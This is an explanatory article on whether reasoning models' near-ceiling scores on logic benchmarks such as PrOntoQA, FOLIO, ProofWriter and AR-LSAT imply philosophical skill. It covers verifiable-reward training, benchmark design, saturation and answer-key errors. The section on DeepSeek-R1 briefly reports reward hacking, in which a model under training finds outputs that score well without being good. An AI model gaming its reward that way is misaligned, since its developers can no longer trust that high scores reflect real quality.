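# What near-ceiling formal logic scores from reasoning models do and do not imply

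## Deductive validity, reasoning models and the question about their scores

Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. AI developers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on logic exercises and train them on similar ones. The current generation of these models, known as reasoning models, answers nearly every item correctly on several of the tests.

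Philosophy consists largely of arguments, and logic is the theory of good arguments, so near-ceiling logic scores might suggest that a reasoning model is also good at philosophy, including ethics. Whether they do depends on what the tests cover, what the training rewards and what kinds of questions remain open in philosophy.

### Valid and sound arguments

An argument, in the logician's sense, is a set of sentences, one of which is the conclusion. The others are the premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Here is one, adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*:

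- All toasters are made of gold.
- Everything made of gold is a time machine.
- So all toasters are time machines.

The toaster argument is valid even though both its premises are false, because anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the conclusion. It is not sound, because a sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, whereas validity alone guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are.

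An argument can also go wrong when everything in it is true. During the papacy of John Paul II, someone might have argued that all popes live in the Vatican, that John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. This argument is invalid because it has the same pattern as "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball", and logicians usually hold that validity depends only on the pattern. The pope argument still has a true conclusion, which shows that finding a flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion.

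### First-order logic and the three verdicts

The logical pattern of an ordinary sentence is often hard to see from its wording. "Clinton is a lame duck" has the same grammar as "Tony is a ferocious tiger", but we can infer that Tony is a tiger and not that Clinton is a duck. Logicians therefore use artificial languages in which the pattern is visible. The standard one, first-order logic, has names for individuals, predicates that apply to them ("is a toaster", "is a parent of"), symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and two quantifiers, ∀ for "all" and ∃ for "some". The first toaster premise becomes ∀x (Tx → Gx), which means that for every x, if x is a toaster, then x is made of gold. An interpretation of such a language specifies a collection of objects, which object each name refers to, and which objects each predicate applies to. An argument is valid if no interpretation makes all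 its premises true and its conclusion false.

So one interpretation with true premises and a false conclusion, called a countermodel, is enough to prove an argument invalid. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a test of several logical skills, gives a small one for the basketball pattern (all F are G; a is G; so a is F). Suppose only two objects exist, 0 and 1. Let F apply only to 0, let G apply to both, and let "a" name 1. Then everything that is F is also G, and a is G, but a is not F.

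A proof shows that an argument is valid through a chain of steps that each follow a fixed rule. Every valid first-order argument has a proof. No program can correctly sort all first-order arguments into valid and invalid, but programs can do so for some restricted parts of the language, so Rabern and colleagues use only formulas with at most two variables.

Many tests require a model to decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises, contradicts them, or is left undetermined by them. For example, if the premises are that all raths are uffish and that Zindle is a rath, then "Zindle is uffish" follows, "Zindle is not uffish" contradicts them, and "everything uffish is a rath" is undetermined. *LogicSkills* borrows nonsense words like these from Lewis Carroll so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. A three-way item therefore contains two questions about validity, whether the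 statement follows from the premises and whether its negation does.

The labels in logic tests can mislead newcomers. FOLIO, a widely used set of first-order logic problems in plain English, uses True, False and Uncertain. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) tells models taking this test that True means provable from the supplied facts and rules, without outside knowledge. "All toasters are time machines" is therefore True if the premises entail it. The same instructions tell models to answer Uncertain if their reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions. This departs from classical logic, in which anything follows from contradictory premises. Such cases are rare, but they show that even a logic test depends on some chosen conventions.

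### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that letting models generate intermediate steps has led to especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. All the major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

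*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the method fairly fully. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it questions with known answers. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, some of them many thousands of words long. A simple program compared each response's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward, for correct formatting, matters less here. The researchers put no constraint on the reasoning before the answer.

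The algorithm then compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

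Training with this crude signal raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and came to include passages in which it rechecked earlier steps or tried another approach, although the researchers had given it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage.

A reward of this kind, based on an automatic check that the answer is right, is called a verifiable reward. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly available models. Earlier chatbot training had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a response. DeepSeek's researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, the model being trained tends to find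 outputs that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. They did use reward models for creative writing, role-play and other general requests, where they had no answer key. They added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Automatic checks work best where an answer has one unambiguous form, as *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out. Logic fits that description unusually well. For example, *Logic-RL* (2025) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles for training, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would be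 a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. A program can write such puzzles from templates and add characters to make them harder. With eight characters, the most that *Logic-RL* uses, there are only 256 combinations of knights and knaves, so a computer can try them all and confirm that exactly one fits.

Arguments in first-order logic can also be marked without a person, though they need a more sophisticated checker. Rabern and colleagues use a program to generate sets of three to five premises that could all be true together. They then use Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to find a conclusion that follows from the premises, and add five similar-looking conclusions that do not.

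Developers have made heavy use of this. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, offer more than 100 programs that generate and check a practically unlimited supply of problems, including logic problems. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports building a generator and a checker for each of 22 kinds of puzzle, producing about 10,000 problems, and adjusting the difficulty as the model improved. DeepSeek's training set included 15,000 logic questions. A high score on a logic test therefore often comes from problems close to those the model has practised, which affects what the score can show.

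In the DeepSeek scheme, the reward depends on the final answer and the layout, so a lucky guess among three verdicts receives the same reward as a flawless proof. DeepSeek's researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they found it hard to determine whether a proof is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic among the fields where software can check proofs. This requires the model to write its proof in a formal language, whereas a multiple-choice logic question does not require a proof.

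### Open philosophical questions

Most philosophical questions have no answer key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if, roughly, there is no answer known to be right that anyone could realistically consult and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Their examples include ethics, free will and consciousness. Here, "open philosophical question" means a question of this kind.

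Scientists may not know whether a certain chemical causes cancer, but they broadly agree on how to find out, so the question is not open in this sense. Open questions are also not just matters of taste, because people who disagree about the answer can still agree about the strength of some arguments. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this is a sensible point against someone who has ignored the problem, and nearly irrelevant against someone who has limited the theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues rely on such agreement when they have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions.

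Many subjects mix questions that proof can settle with questions it can't. In voting theory, a proof can show whether a given list of requirements for a voting rule is consistent, but which requirements the rule ought to meet is an open question.

Even philosophical skills that look close to logic are difficult to mark. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, a standard exercise in philosophy that resembles building a countermodel. A program can check a small countermodel instantly, but judging these counterexamples required human experts, who agreed only moderately well about which ones worked. A language model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many as the experts did. A developer who used that judge to assign rewards would reward many counterexamples that philosophers reject.

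### From score to judgment in three steps

The inference from logic scores to philosophy is easier to assess in pieces:

1. **From a high score to mastery of the test.** The model gets nearly all the items right, so it can reliably solve problems of the kind the test contains.
2. **From mastery of the test to general deductive ability.** A model that reliably solves those problems can tell what follows from what in general, including in longer arguments, on unfamiliar subjects and in untidy prose.
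3. **From deductive ability to philosophical judgment.** A model that can tell what follows from what is also good at deciding which premises to accept, how much an argument weighs and what to conclude on an open question.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The first can fail because the test may contain wrong official answers, or the model may have seen the items before, which makes the score a poor measure even of how well the model reasons on that test. The second can fail because logic involves more than one skill. Rabern and colleagues found that most of the models they tried in 2025 were good at picking out valid conclusions but much worse at building countermodels, although one model that wrote very long chains of thought did well at both.

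The third step, unlike the first two, goes beyond deduction. One argument holds that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a trivial benefit, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is therefore wrong. A first-year student can see that the argument is valid. People who reject the conclusion reject a premise, perhaps by denying that the benefit is trivial, and no one can tell from a perfect logic score whether they are right to do so.

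None of this implies that reasoning models have poor philosophical judgment. As with the pope argument, the conclusion could be true even if this argument for it fails, and there may be better evidence for it.

The question matters in practice because people may one day rely on AI for questions of value, such as what they owe to future generations or whether an AI system can itself be conscious. Cooper and colleagues want models that help people reason well about such questions, and they identify the lack of known right answers as the main obstacle. DeepSeek's procedure needs a stored answer to compare with the model's, and no agreed answer exists for a question like whether people have free will. Logic is one of the few parts of philosophy that a computer can mark, so logic scores are plentiful and easy to produce, while direct evidence about philosophical judgment is slow and expensive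 to collect. It is therefore easy to treat logic scores as a substitute for that evidence.

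## The logic tests and how reasoning models score on them

Most logic tests for language models are one of two kinds. In the first, the model reads a set of sentences and judges whether another sentence follows from them. In the second, it solves a puzzle with exactly one solution, such as working out who lives in which house. The tests differ widely in how many steps a problem takes and how natural its language is, so a model can be nearly perfect on one and mediocre on another.

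### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a test in which a program writes every problem. The program generates a small theory in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts (Bob is big) and 1 to 9 rules (big people are rough). It then applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows, records how many steps each result took, and turns the theory and some questions into English using fixed sentence patterns. The number of steps is the question's depth. At depth 0 the answer is already among the facts, and at depth 5 the model has to chain five rules. Answers are split evenly between true and false, so guessing scores 50%.

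Scores on the test were near the ceiling from the start. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, on about 70,000 questions from the same program, and it answered 99.2% of new questions correctly. When it was trained only on depth-0 questions, it got all the new depth-0 questions right but only 11% of the depth-5 ones. That is much worse than guessing, presumably because the model treated anything missing from the text as false. When it was trained on questions up to depth 3, it got 97.6% at depth 5. So it had learned something more general than the training questions, though Clark and colleagues left open whether to call this reasoning.

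RuleTaker's rules can also express much harder problems than its program normally produces. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows how to rewrite any 3-SAT problem as a set of RuleTaker rules. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold at once. No known method solves every such problem quickly. A high RuleTaker score therefore covers only the fairly easy problems that tend to come up when a program picks facts and rules at random.

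In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) revised the RuleTaker problems, added a version with a third verdict, Unknown, and trained a model to write out its proofs. The model answered 99.2% of the original RuleTaker questions correctly, but its proofs were correct somewhat less often. Later researchers mostly use the version with three verdicts, which differs from the two-verdict version more than it may seem to.

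### Closed-world and open-world answers

Here is a problem adapted from one that Tafjord and colleagues use as an illustration. The facts are that Erin is young, Charlie is big, Charlie is blue, and Dave is white. There are four rules:

1. Anyone who is young and not kind is big.
2. Anyone who is blue is kind.
3. Anyone who is kind is young.
4. Anyone who is big and young is quiet.

The model has to decide, for each of the three people, whether that person is quiet.

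Charlie is blue, so Charlie is kind (rule 2) and therefore young (rule 3). Charlie is also big, so Charlie is quiet (rule 4). This proof has a depth of 3.

We know only that Dave is white, and no rule mentions being white, so we can't prove that he is quiet or that he isn't. Under the closed-world rule, whatever we can't prove is false, so the official answer to "Dave is quiet" is False. Under the open-world rule, a statement is false only if we can prove its negation, so the answer is Unknown.

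The choice between the closed-world and open-world rules can turn False into Unknown, and Erin's case shows that it can also determine whether a proof is possible. Only rule 2 can prove that someone is kind, and it requires that person to be blue. Nothing shows that Erin is blue, so under the closed-world rule, Erin is not kind. Because Erin is also young, rule 1 then proves that Erin is big, and rule 4 proves that Erin is quiet. Under the open-world rule, we don't know whether Erin is kind, so we can't use rule 1 to begin this proof.

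| Statement | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown |
| Dave is quiet | False | Unknown |

Only the open-world answers match validity as logicians define it. "Erin is quiet" does not follow from the facts and rules, because there is a countermodel in which Erin is young and kind but neither big nor quiet. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, but it can overturn a closed-world conclusion. If we learn that Erin is blue, it follows that Erin is kind, so rule 1 no longer applies and the closed-world answer changes from True to False.

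The closed-world rule is sensible for some purposes, such as reading a railway timetable, where people conclude that a train that isn't listed doesn't run. But a model that has learned one convention will get many answers wrong under the other, even if it applies the rules correctly. Guessing also scores about 50% in the version with two verdicts and 33% in the version with three, if the answers are evenly split. A ProofWriter score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

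### PrOntoQA

A model may answer a logic problem about cats and mammals from what it already knows, without reasoning. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed PrOntoQA to distinguish reasoning from recall. A program generates each problem from an ontology, here a chain of categories, each belonging to the next, along with some properties of their members. The ontology can be true, false (for example, all mammals are cold-blooded) or fictional, with made-up words for the categories.

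A short item in the true version might read: "Every cat is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous. Carnivores are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous."

The proof has two steps. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, and so Fae is not herbivorous. Both steps use *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "all F are G" and "a is F" to "a is G". No PrOntoQA problem requires any other rule. The difficulty comes from irrelevant sentences, added so that a model can't guess the answer from superficial clues, and from forks in the proof. For example, once we know that Fae is a carnivore, we could also validly conclude that Fae is a mammal, but that wouldn't bring us closer to the answer.

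Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, Saparov and He could translate a model's written reasoning back into logic and check each step as well as the final answer. The models they tested in 2022, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, usually made valid steps. But when more than one valid step was available, they often chose one that didn't lead to the answer and never returned to a path that did. This happened much less when the ontology was true, which suggests that the models were partly relying on information about animals from their training.

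### FOLIO

A program can write any number of problems, but their wording is repetitive. RuleTaker, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100 words. For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write the problems instead. The work took 980 hours and produced 487 sets of premises with about 1,430 conclusions. The writers based some of the stories on random Wikipedia articles. For the others, a program combined several syllogisms (arguments with two premises, such as "all F are G; all G are H; so all F are H") into a longer template, which the writers filled in with realistic content.

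One of the Wikipedia stories lists the six types of wild turkey and rules out five of them for Tom, who is a wild turkey. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True, because that is the only type left. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because Joey isn't in the story. Unlike a PrOntoQA problem, this one needs reasoning with "or" and "not". Over a quarter of FOLIO's conclusions need five or more steps.

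Every sentence in FOLIO comes with a translation into first-order logic, and an automatic prover checks that the official answer follows from the translated premises. The writers also had to supply premises that people normally take for granted. If a story places a museum in Lyon and Lyon in France, a reader will conclude that the museum is in France, but a prover can't do so until someone adds the rule that if A is located in B and B is located in C, then A is located in C. The prover can't check whether a translation is faithful to the English, and later researchers have found faulty items in the test.

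FOLIO was much harder than RuleTaker for the models of its time. GPT-4 got only 53.1% of the template-based conclusions right.

### Knights and knaves, and ZebraLogic

A model solves one of the knights-and-knaves puzzles from the previous section only if it correctly classifies every character as a truth-teller or a liar. Each extra character doubles the number of possible combinations, so a score means little without the number of characters.

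Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, used a puzzle in which the combinations multiply much faster. There are several houses in a row, and each has an occupant with a name, a favourite drink, a hobby and so on. One of their small puzzles has three houses. The occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold, they drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

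1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he can't live in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric, who drinks milk, therefore lives in the third house, and the cook lives in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house and the third is taken, so he lives in the second and drinks water. That leaves the first house for Peter, who drinks tea. The photographer doesn't live in the first house and the cook lives in the second, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

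A program writes each puzzle by filling in a grid at random and listing all the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, as long as an automatic solver confirms that only one solution remains. With *N* houses and *M* kinds of attribute, there are (*N*!)^*M* ways to fill in the grid, where *N*! is the number of ways to order *N* things. That is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 for the puzzle above and about 10^17 for the largest, which has six houses and six kinds of attribute.

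Lin and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every cell in the grid is right, which also makes larger puzzles harder because they have more cells. If a model filled in each cell correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would solve only about 70% of the six-by-six grids. Some of the decline on larger puzzles therefore comes from the scoring rule.

### Which tests are near the ceiling

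Reasoning models, including small and cheap ones, generally score near the ceiling on PrOntoQA. At least one strong model from early 2026 scores near the ceiling on AR-LSAT, a test based on the law school admission exam. On the three-verdict version of ProofWriter, some small models score near the ceiling and others don't. The small models that researchers tested in November 2026 did not score near the ceiling on FOLIO or on ProverQA, a newer test with longer proofs. On the puzzle tests, the best scores the benchmarks' creators published were well short of the maximum, but those scores date from early 2025 and March 2026, and newer models have come out since.

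PrOntoQA has the best record of how scores have changed over time. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. They generated 300 problems, 100 each with one, two and three steps, using the hardest setting, which has false ontologies and irrelevant sentences. The plainest of their six prompts just asked the question, while the "bottom up" prompt told the model to start from the facts and apply the rules until it reached an answer.

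| Model | Date | Plain prompt | "Bottom up" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini (original release) | December 2023 | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 73.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | June 2025 | 94.3% | 97% |
| o3 | June 2025 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 98.7% | 100% |

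Guessing on 300 true-or-false questions could produce a score between about 41% and 59%, so GPT-3 and the first Gemini did no better than chance with the plain prompt. A year and a half later, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly. o3's 100% with the "bottom up" prompt covers only 123 problems because of technical failures and limits on computing resources, but o3 also got all 289 problems right with a prompt that included a worked example.

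The right-hand column shows a much smaller change. When told how to proceed, GPT-4 already scored 95% in 2023, and it scored 98.7% with another of the six prompts. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to newer models reasoning step by step without being asked. GPT-4 typically answered the plain prompt in two tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-4o used about 300 and o3 about 900.

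The test is also easy. Its problems need at most three steps, and the researchers call them toy examples that an automatic solver could handle easily. A proof's difficulty also depends on more than its length. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) measures lookahead, the number of steps ahead one has to search to find the right next step. A very long proof without forks needs almost none. The paper cites 2025 work by Rameshkumar and colleagues in which even the leading reasoning models failed abruptly once a problem needed a modest amount of lookahead, although they still had room to write more. That is evidence about 2025 models, but it shows why a perfect score on three-step problems doesn't establish that a model can solve harder ones.

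### FOLIO and ProofWriter in November 2026

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reports the newest results comparing several of these tests. It gave five recent models about 200 problems from each of four tests. For ProverQA, the fourth test, a language model wrote the stories and an automatic prover confirmed the answers. Canoğlu and Qara used its hard problems, which take six to nine steps. The ProofWriter problems were open-world and had depths from 1 to 5. For FOLIO, they left out 22 items that earlier researchers had identified as faulty. The scores below are for prompts that asked for brief reasoning and then a verdict.

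| Model | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.5% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% | 96.0% | 76.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.0% | 72.9% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 71.9% |
| Average | 99.5% | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.0% |

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher than the models in this table. Four of the five are lightweight models, which developers offer as cheaper and faster alternatives to their main ones, and Grok 4.3 ran on a low reasoning setting. The table also shows that the same model can get a perfect score on one logic test and a much lower score on another. GPT-5 Nano scored 100% on PrOntoQA but 59% on ProverQA, where guessing gets 33%.

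In 2020, a much more primitive model scored 99.2% on RuleTaker's questions, while recent models average 87% on the closely related ProofWriter. But the 2020 model had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same program that wrote the test, and it could do nothing else. It also had only two verdicts to choose from. The recent models are general-purpose systems that had to follow the instructions in a prompt and choose among three verdicts, which added another way to go wrong.

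Most of the models' mistakes involved the third verdict, "uncertain". On the three tests that allow it, the models gave that verdict for 27% of the statements whose official answer was True, and they called only 0.2% of those statements False. Canoğlu and Qara also asked the models for a structured proof with each answer, and an automatic prover confirmed 93% of the individual proof steps. On ProverQA, the proofs behind the mistaken "uncertain" verdicts were mostly valid but only about half as long as the successful ones. The models usually erred by stopping too early and treating their failure to find a proof as a sign that none existed, rather than by drawing wrong conclusions.

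This also explains why outside help worked well. When a model answered "uncertain", Canoğlu and Qara had the prover try to settle the question from the premises and the steps it had already confirmed. This raised the average to 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA. Such scores measure the model and prover together, but are easy to mistake for scores of the model alone.

### The law school test

AR-LSAT consists of questions from the analytical reasoning section of the Law School Admission Test, also known as "logic games". Each question describes a situation with some constraints and offers several answers. For example, Ann, Ben and Cal might each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, with Ann speaking before Ben. A question might ask which statement must be true ("Ben does not speak on Monday") or which could be true ("Cal speaks on Monday"). Showing that a statement must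 be true requires a proof, but one schedule that satisfies all the constraints and in which the statement is true is enough to show that it could be.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several generations of models on the 230 public test questions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o got 36.1% right. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, got 83.0%, and Kimi-K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, got 95.7%. That is a very large increase in under two years on questions written to challenge law school applicants.

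Ni and colleagues tried to improve such scores by having the model translate each question into a program, which an automatic solver then runs. This greatly raised GPT-4o's score, to 78.0%, but made no real difference to Kimi-K2.5's (95.4%). Kimi-K2.5 had only ten wrong answers left to correct, and some of those may not have been wrong. When the researchers reviewed the test, they had to change the official answers to eight questions and remove a ninth.

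### Grid puzzles and pencil puzzles

Lin and colleagues published ZebraLogic in early 2025 and reported a "curse of complexity", a steep fall in accuracy as the puzzles grew. Most models solved few puzzles with more than about ten million possible grids. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available model they tried, solved 22.5% of the medium-sized puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. Giving models up to 128 attempts at each puzzle didn't remove the problem. The researchers took these results to suggest inherent limits in how the language models of the time reasoned.

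But even in these results, reasoning models were a partial exception. The best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2% of all the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%, and OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0%, although the researchers ran o1 three times and took its best result. On the largest puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 17%. o1 wrote longer chains of thought for harder puzzles, up to some level of difficulty. These results fit the view that complexity sets a threshold and that training and longer reasoning can move it. On AR-LSAT, which also involves arranging things under constraints, DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as on ZebraLogic, but Kimi-K2.5 scored much higher a year later. So the early-2025 results don't show where the threshold is now.

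Harder puzzles are readily available. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) collected more than 62,000 puzzles from a Japanese puzzle community and tested models on 300 of them. These covered 20 types, including sudoku and nurikabe, in which the player shades cells to form islands. A solver program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In the first, the model had to give the complete solution in a single response. In the second, it could make moves, use a program to check whether the board broke any rules, and start again.

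In March 2026, the best score for a single response was 27.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. GPT-5.2 scored 27.0% at its highest reasoning setting and 0.3% with reasoning switched off, so nearly all of its success depended on reasoning. Letting it check its moves also helped greatly, raising its score from 20.2% to 56.0% on the 84 puzzles it tried both ways. Scores varied widely by puzzle type. The best model for each type solved all the norinori puzzles (which involve shading pairs of cells), a third of the sudokus and about 7% of the heyawake puzzles (which involve shading cells in rooms).

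In the second way of testing, the checking program reports which rule the model has broken and where, so the model can find a solution partly by trial and error. The single-response score is closer to a measure of unaided deduction, but it also depends on the model writing out dozens of moves as coordinates without a mistake.

### Gaps in the record

The newest and strongest models often have no published scores on tests like these. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. Once a company's models did well on a test, the company tended to report it less often or drop it, since a test that every new model passes no longer helps tell them apart. By late 2025, a model from at least one of the companies had reached 80% on each of 27 of the tests. Of the other 25, 60% had come out that year.

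Outside researchers supply some of the missing scores, but they often use cheaper models, as Canoğlu and Qara mostly did, because a full comparison takes thousands of runs. As a result, the published scores on the older logic tests come mainly from small recent models and from models that were leading a year or more ago. When a leading model has no score on an old and easy test like PrOntoQA, it is more likely that no one at the company thought the result worth reporting than that the model did badly.

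## What a score near the maximum can measure

Researchers usually call a test saturated once models score near the maximum on it. A saturated test can still show that a model has mastered a kind of problem, but only if the answer key is right, the test has enough items and the model hasn't memorized the answers.

### Two kinds of saturation

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of saturation that people often confuse. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score about 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%. The paper compares a test to a school exam. If a few students get full marks, the exam can still separate the others, but if nearly everyone gets an A, teachers can't use it to tell students apart.

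A test becomes useless for ranking models in general only when it reaches discriminative saturation, as PrOntoQA has now that even lightweight models get nearly every item right. AR-LSAT, the law school test, is close to ceiling saturation, but the gap of almost 60 points between Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o shows that it still separates strong models from weak ones.

Tests also differ in how widely they spread models' scores. On MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also had these models write formal proofs, which a program checked line by line. On one such task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, 45 points above DeepSeek 3.1 at 49%, and GPT-4.1 scored 35%.

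*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated if the five best models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest yet reached. Nearly half of the 60 tests examined were saturated by this definition, and older tests were more likely to be. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, though only four of the tests had secret questions. Large tests are also more likely to count as saturated, because the paper's method estimates the noise in scores on a 10,000-item test as if the test had only 100 items.

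Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation isn't always bad news. If a test measured a task well, saturation means that models can now do that task. A near-ceiling score can therefore be strong evidence that a model has mastered the test's problems, even when it can't show which of two models is better.

### The errors in FOLIO

All of this assumes the official answers are correct. Researchers have checked those answers most thoroughly for FOLIO, which pairs stories in plain English with translations into first-order logic.

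*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) audited FOLIO's validation set, which researchers often use for testing. Two reviewers who had studied logic each checked half of the entries and then went over the other's half. A sentence counted as ambiguous if it had at least two defensible translations that were not logically equivalent. In 9.1% of cases the reviewers disagreed about whether a formalization was correct, and in 10.2% they disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous. They settled these disagreements by discussion.

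The reviewers found faulty formalizations in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%) and ambiguous sentences in 49 (17.8%). The entries consist of 73 stories and 202 conclusions. Only the conclusions have answer labels, and the reviewers corrected 17 of those 202 labels (8.4%).

The 42.5% figure also needs care because a single bad sentence makes a whole story count as faulty, and stories average about six sentences. If each faulty entry contained only one bad sentence, about 18% of the roughly 640 sentences would be wrong.

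Some of the faults are typing errors. In a story about a woman called Bonnie, one formula spells her name "bonne", and a theorem prover would treat the two spellings as different people. More often, the formula is grammatical but has the wrong meaning. For example, in MALLS, a second set of translations that Brunello and colleagues audited, one English sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them.

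Faulty formulas matter when the task is to translate English into logic. They don't directly affect a model that reads the English story and answers True, False or Uncertain, because it never sees them. Brunello and colleagues scored three models on translation before and after correcting FOLIO. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini rose from 48.4% to 61.5%. The gap between them grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. The original errors had hidden most of this difference, since a model that translates well loses more points to a bad answer key. Part of the improvement may have come from the corrected list of predicates that the models also received.

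Wrong labels are the more serious problem for FOLIO's usual task, and estimates of their number differ. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports 22 faulty items among the 204 conclusions in their copy of the validation set. Four had a formula with unbalanced parentheses, and 10 had different numbers of formulas and premises. Only the other 8 had an official label that differed from the answer a theorem prover derived.

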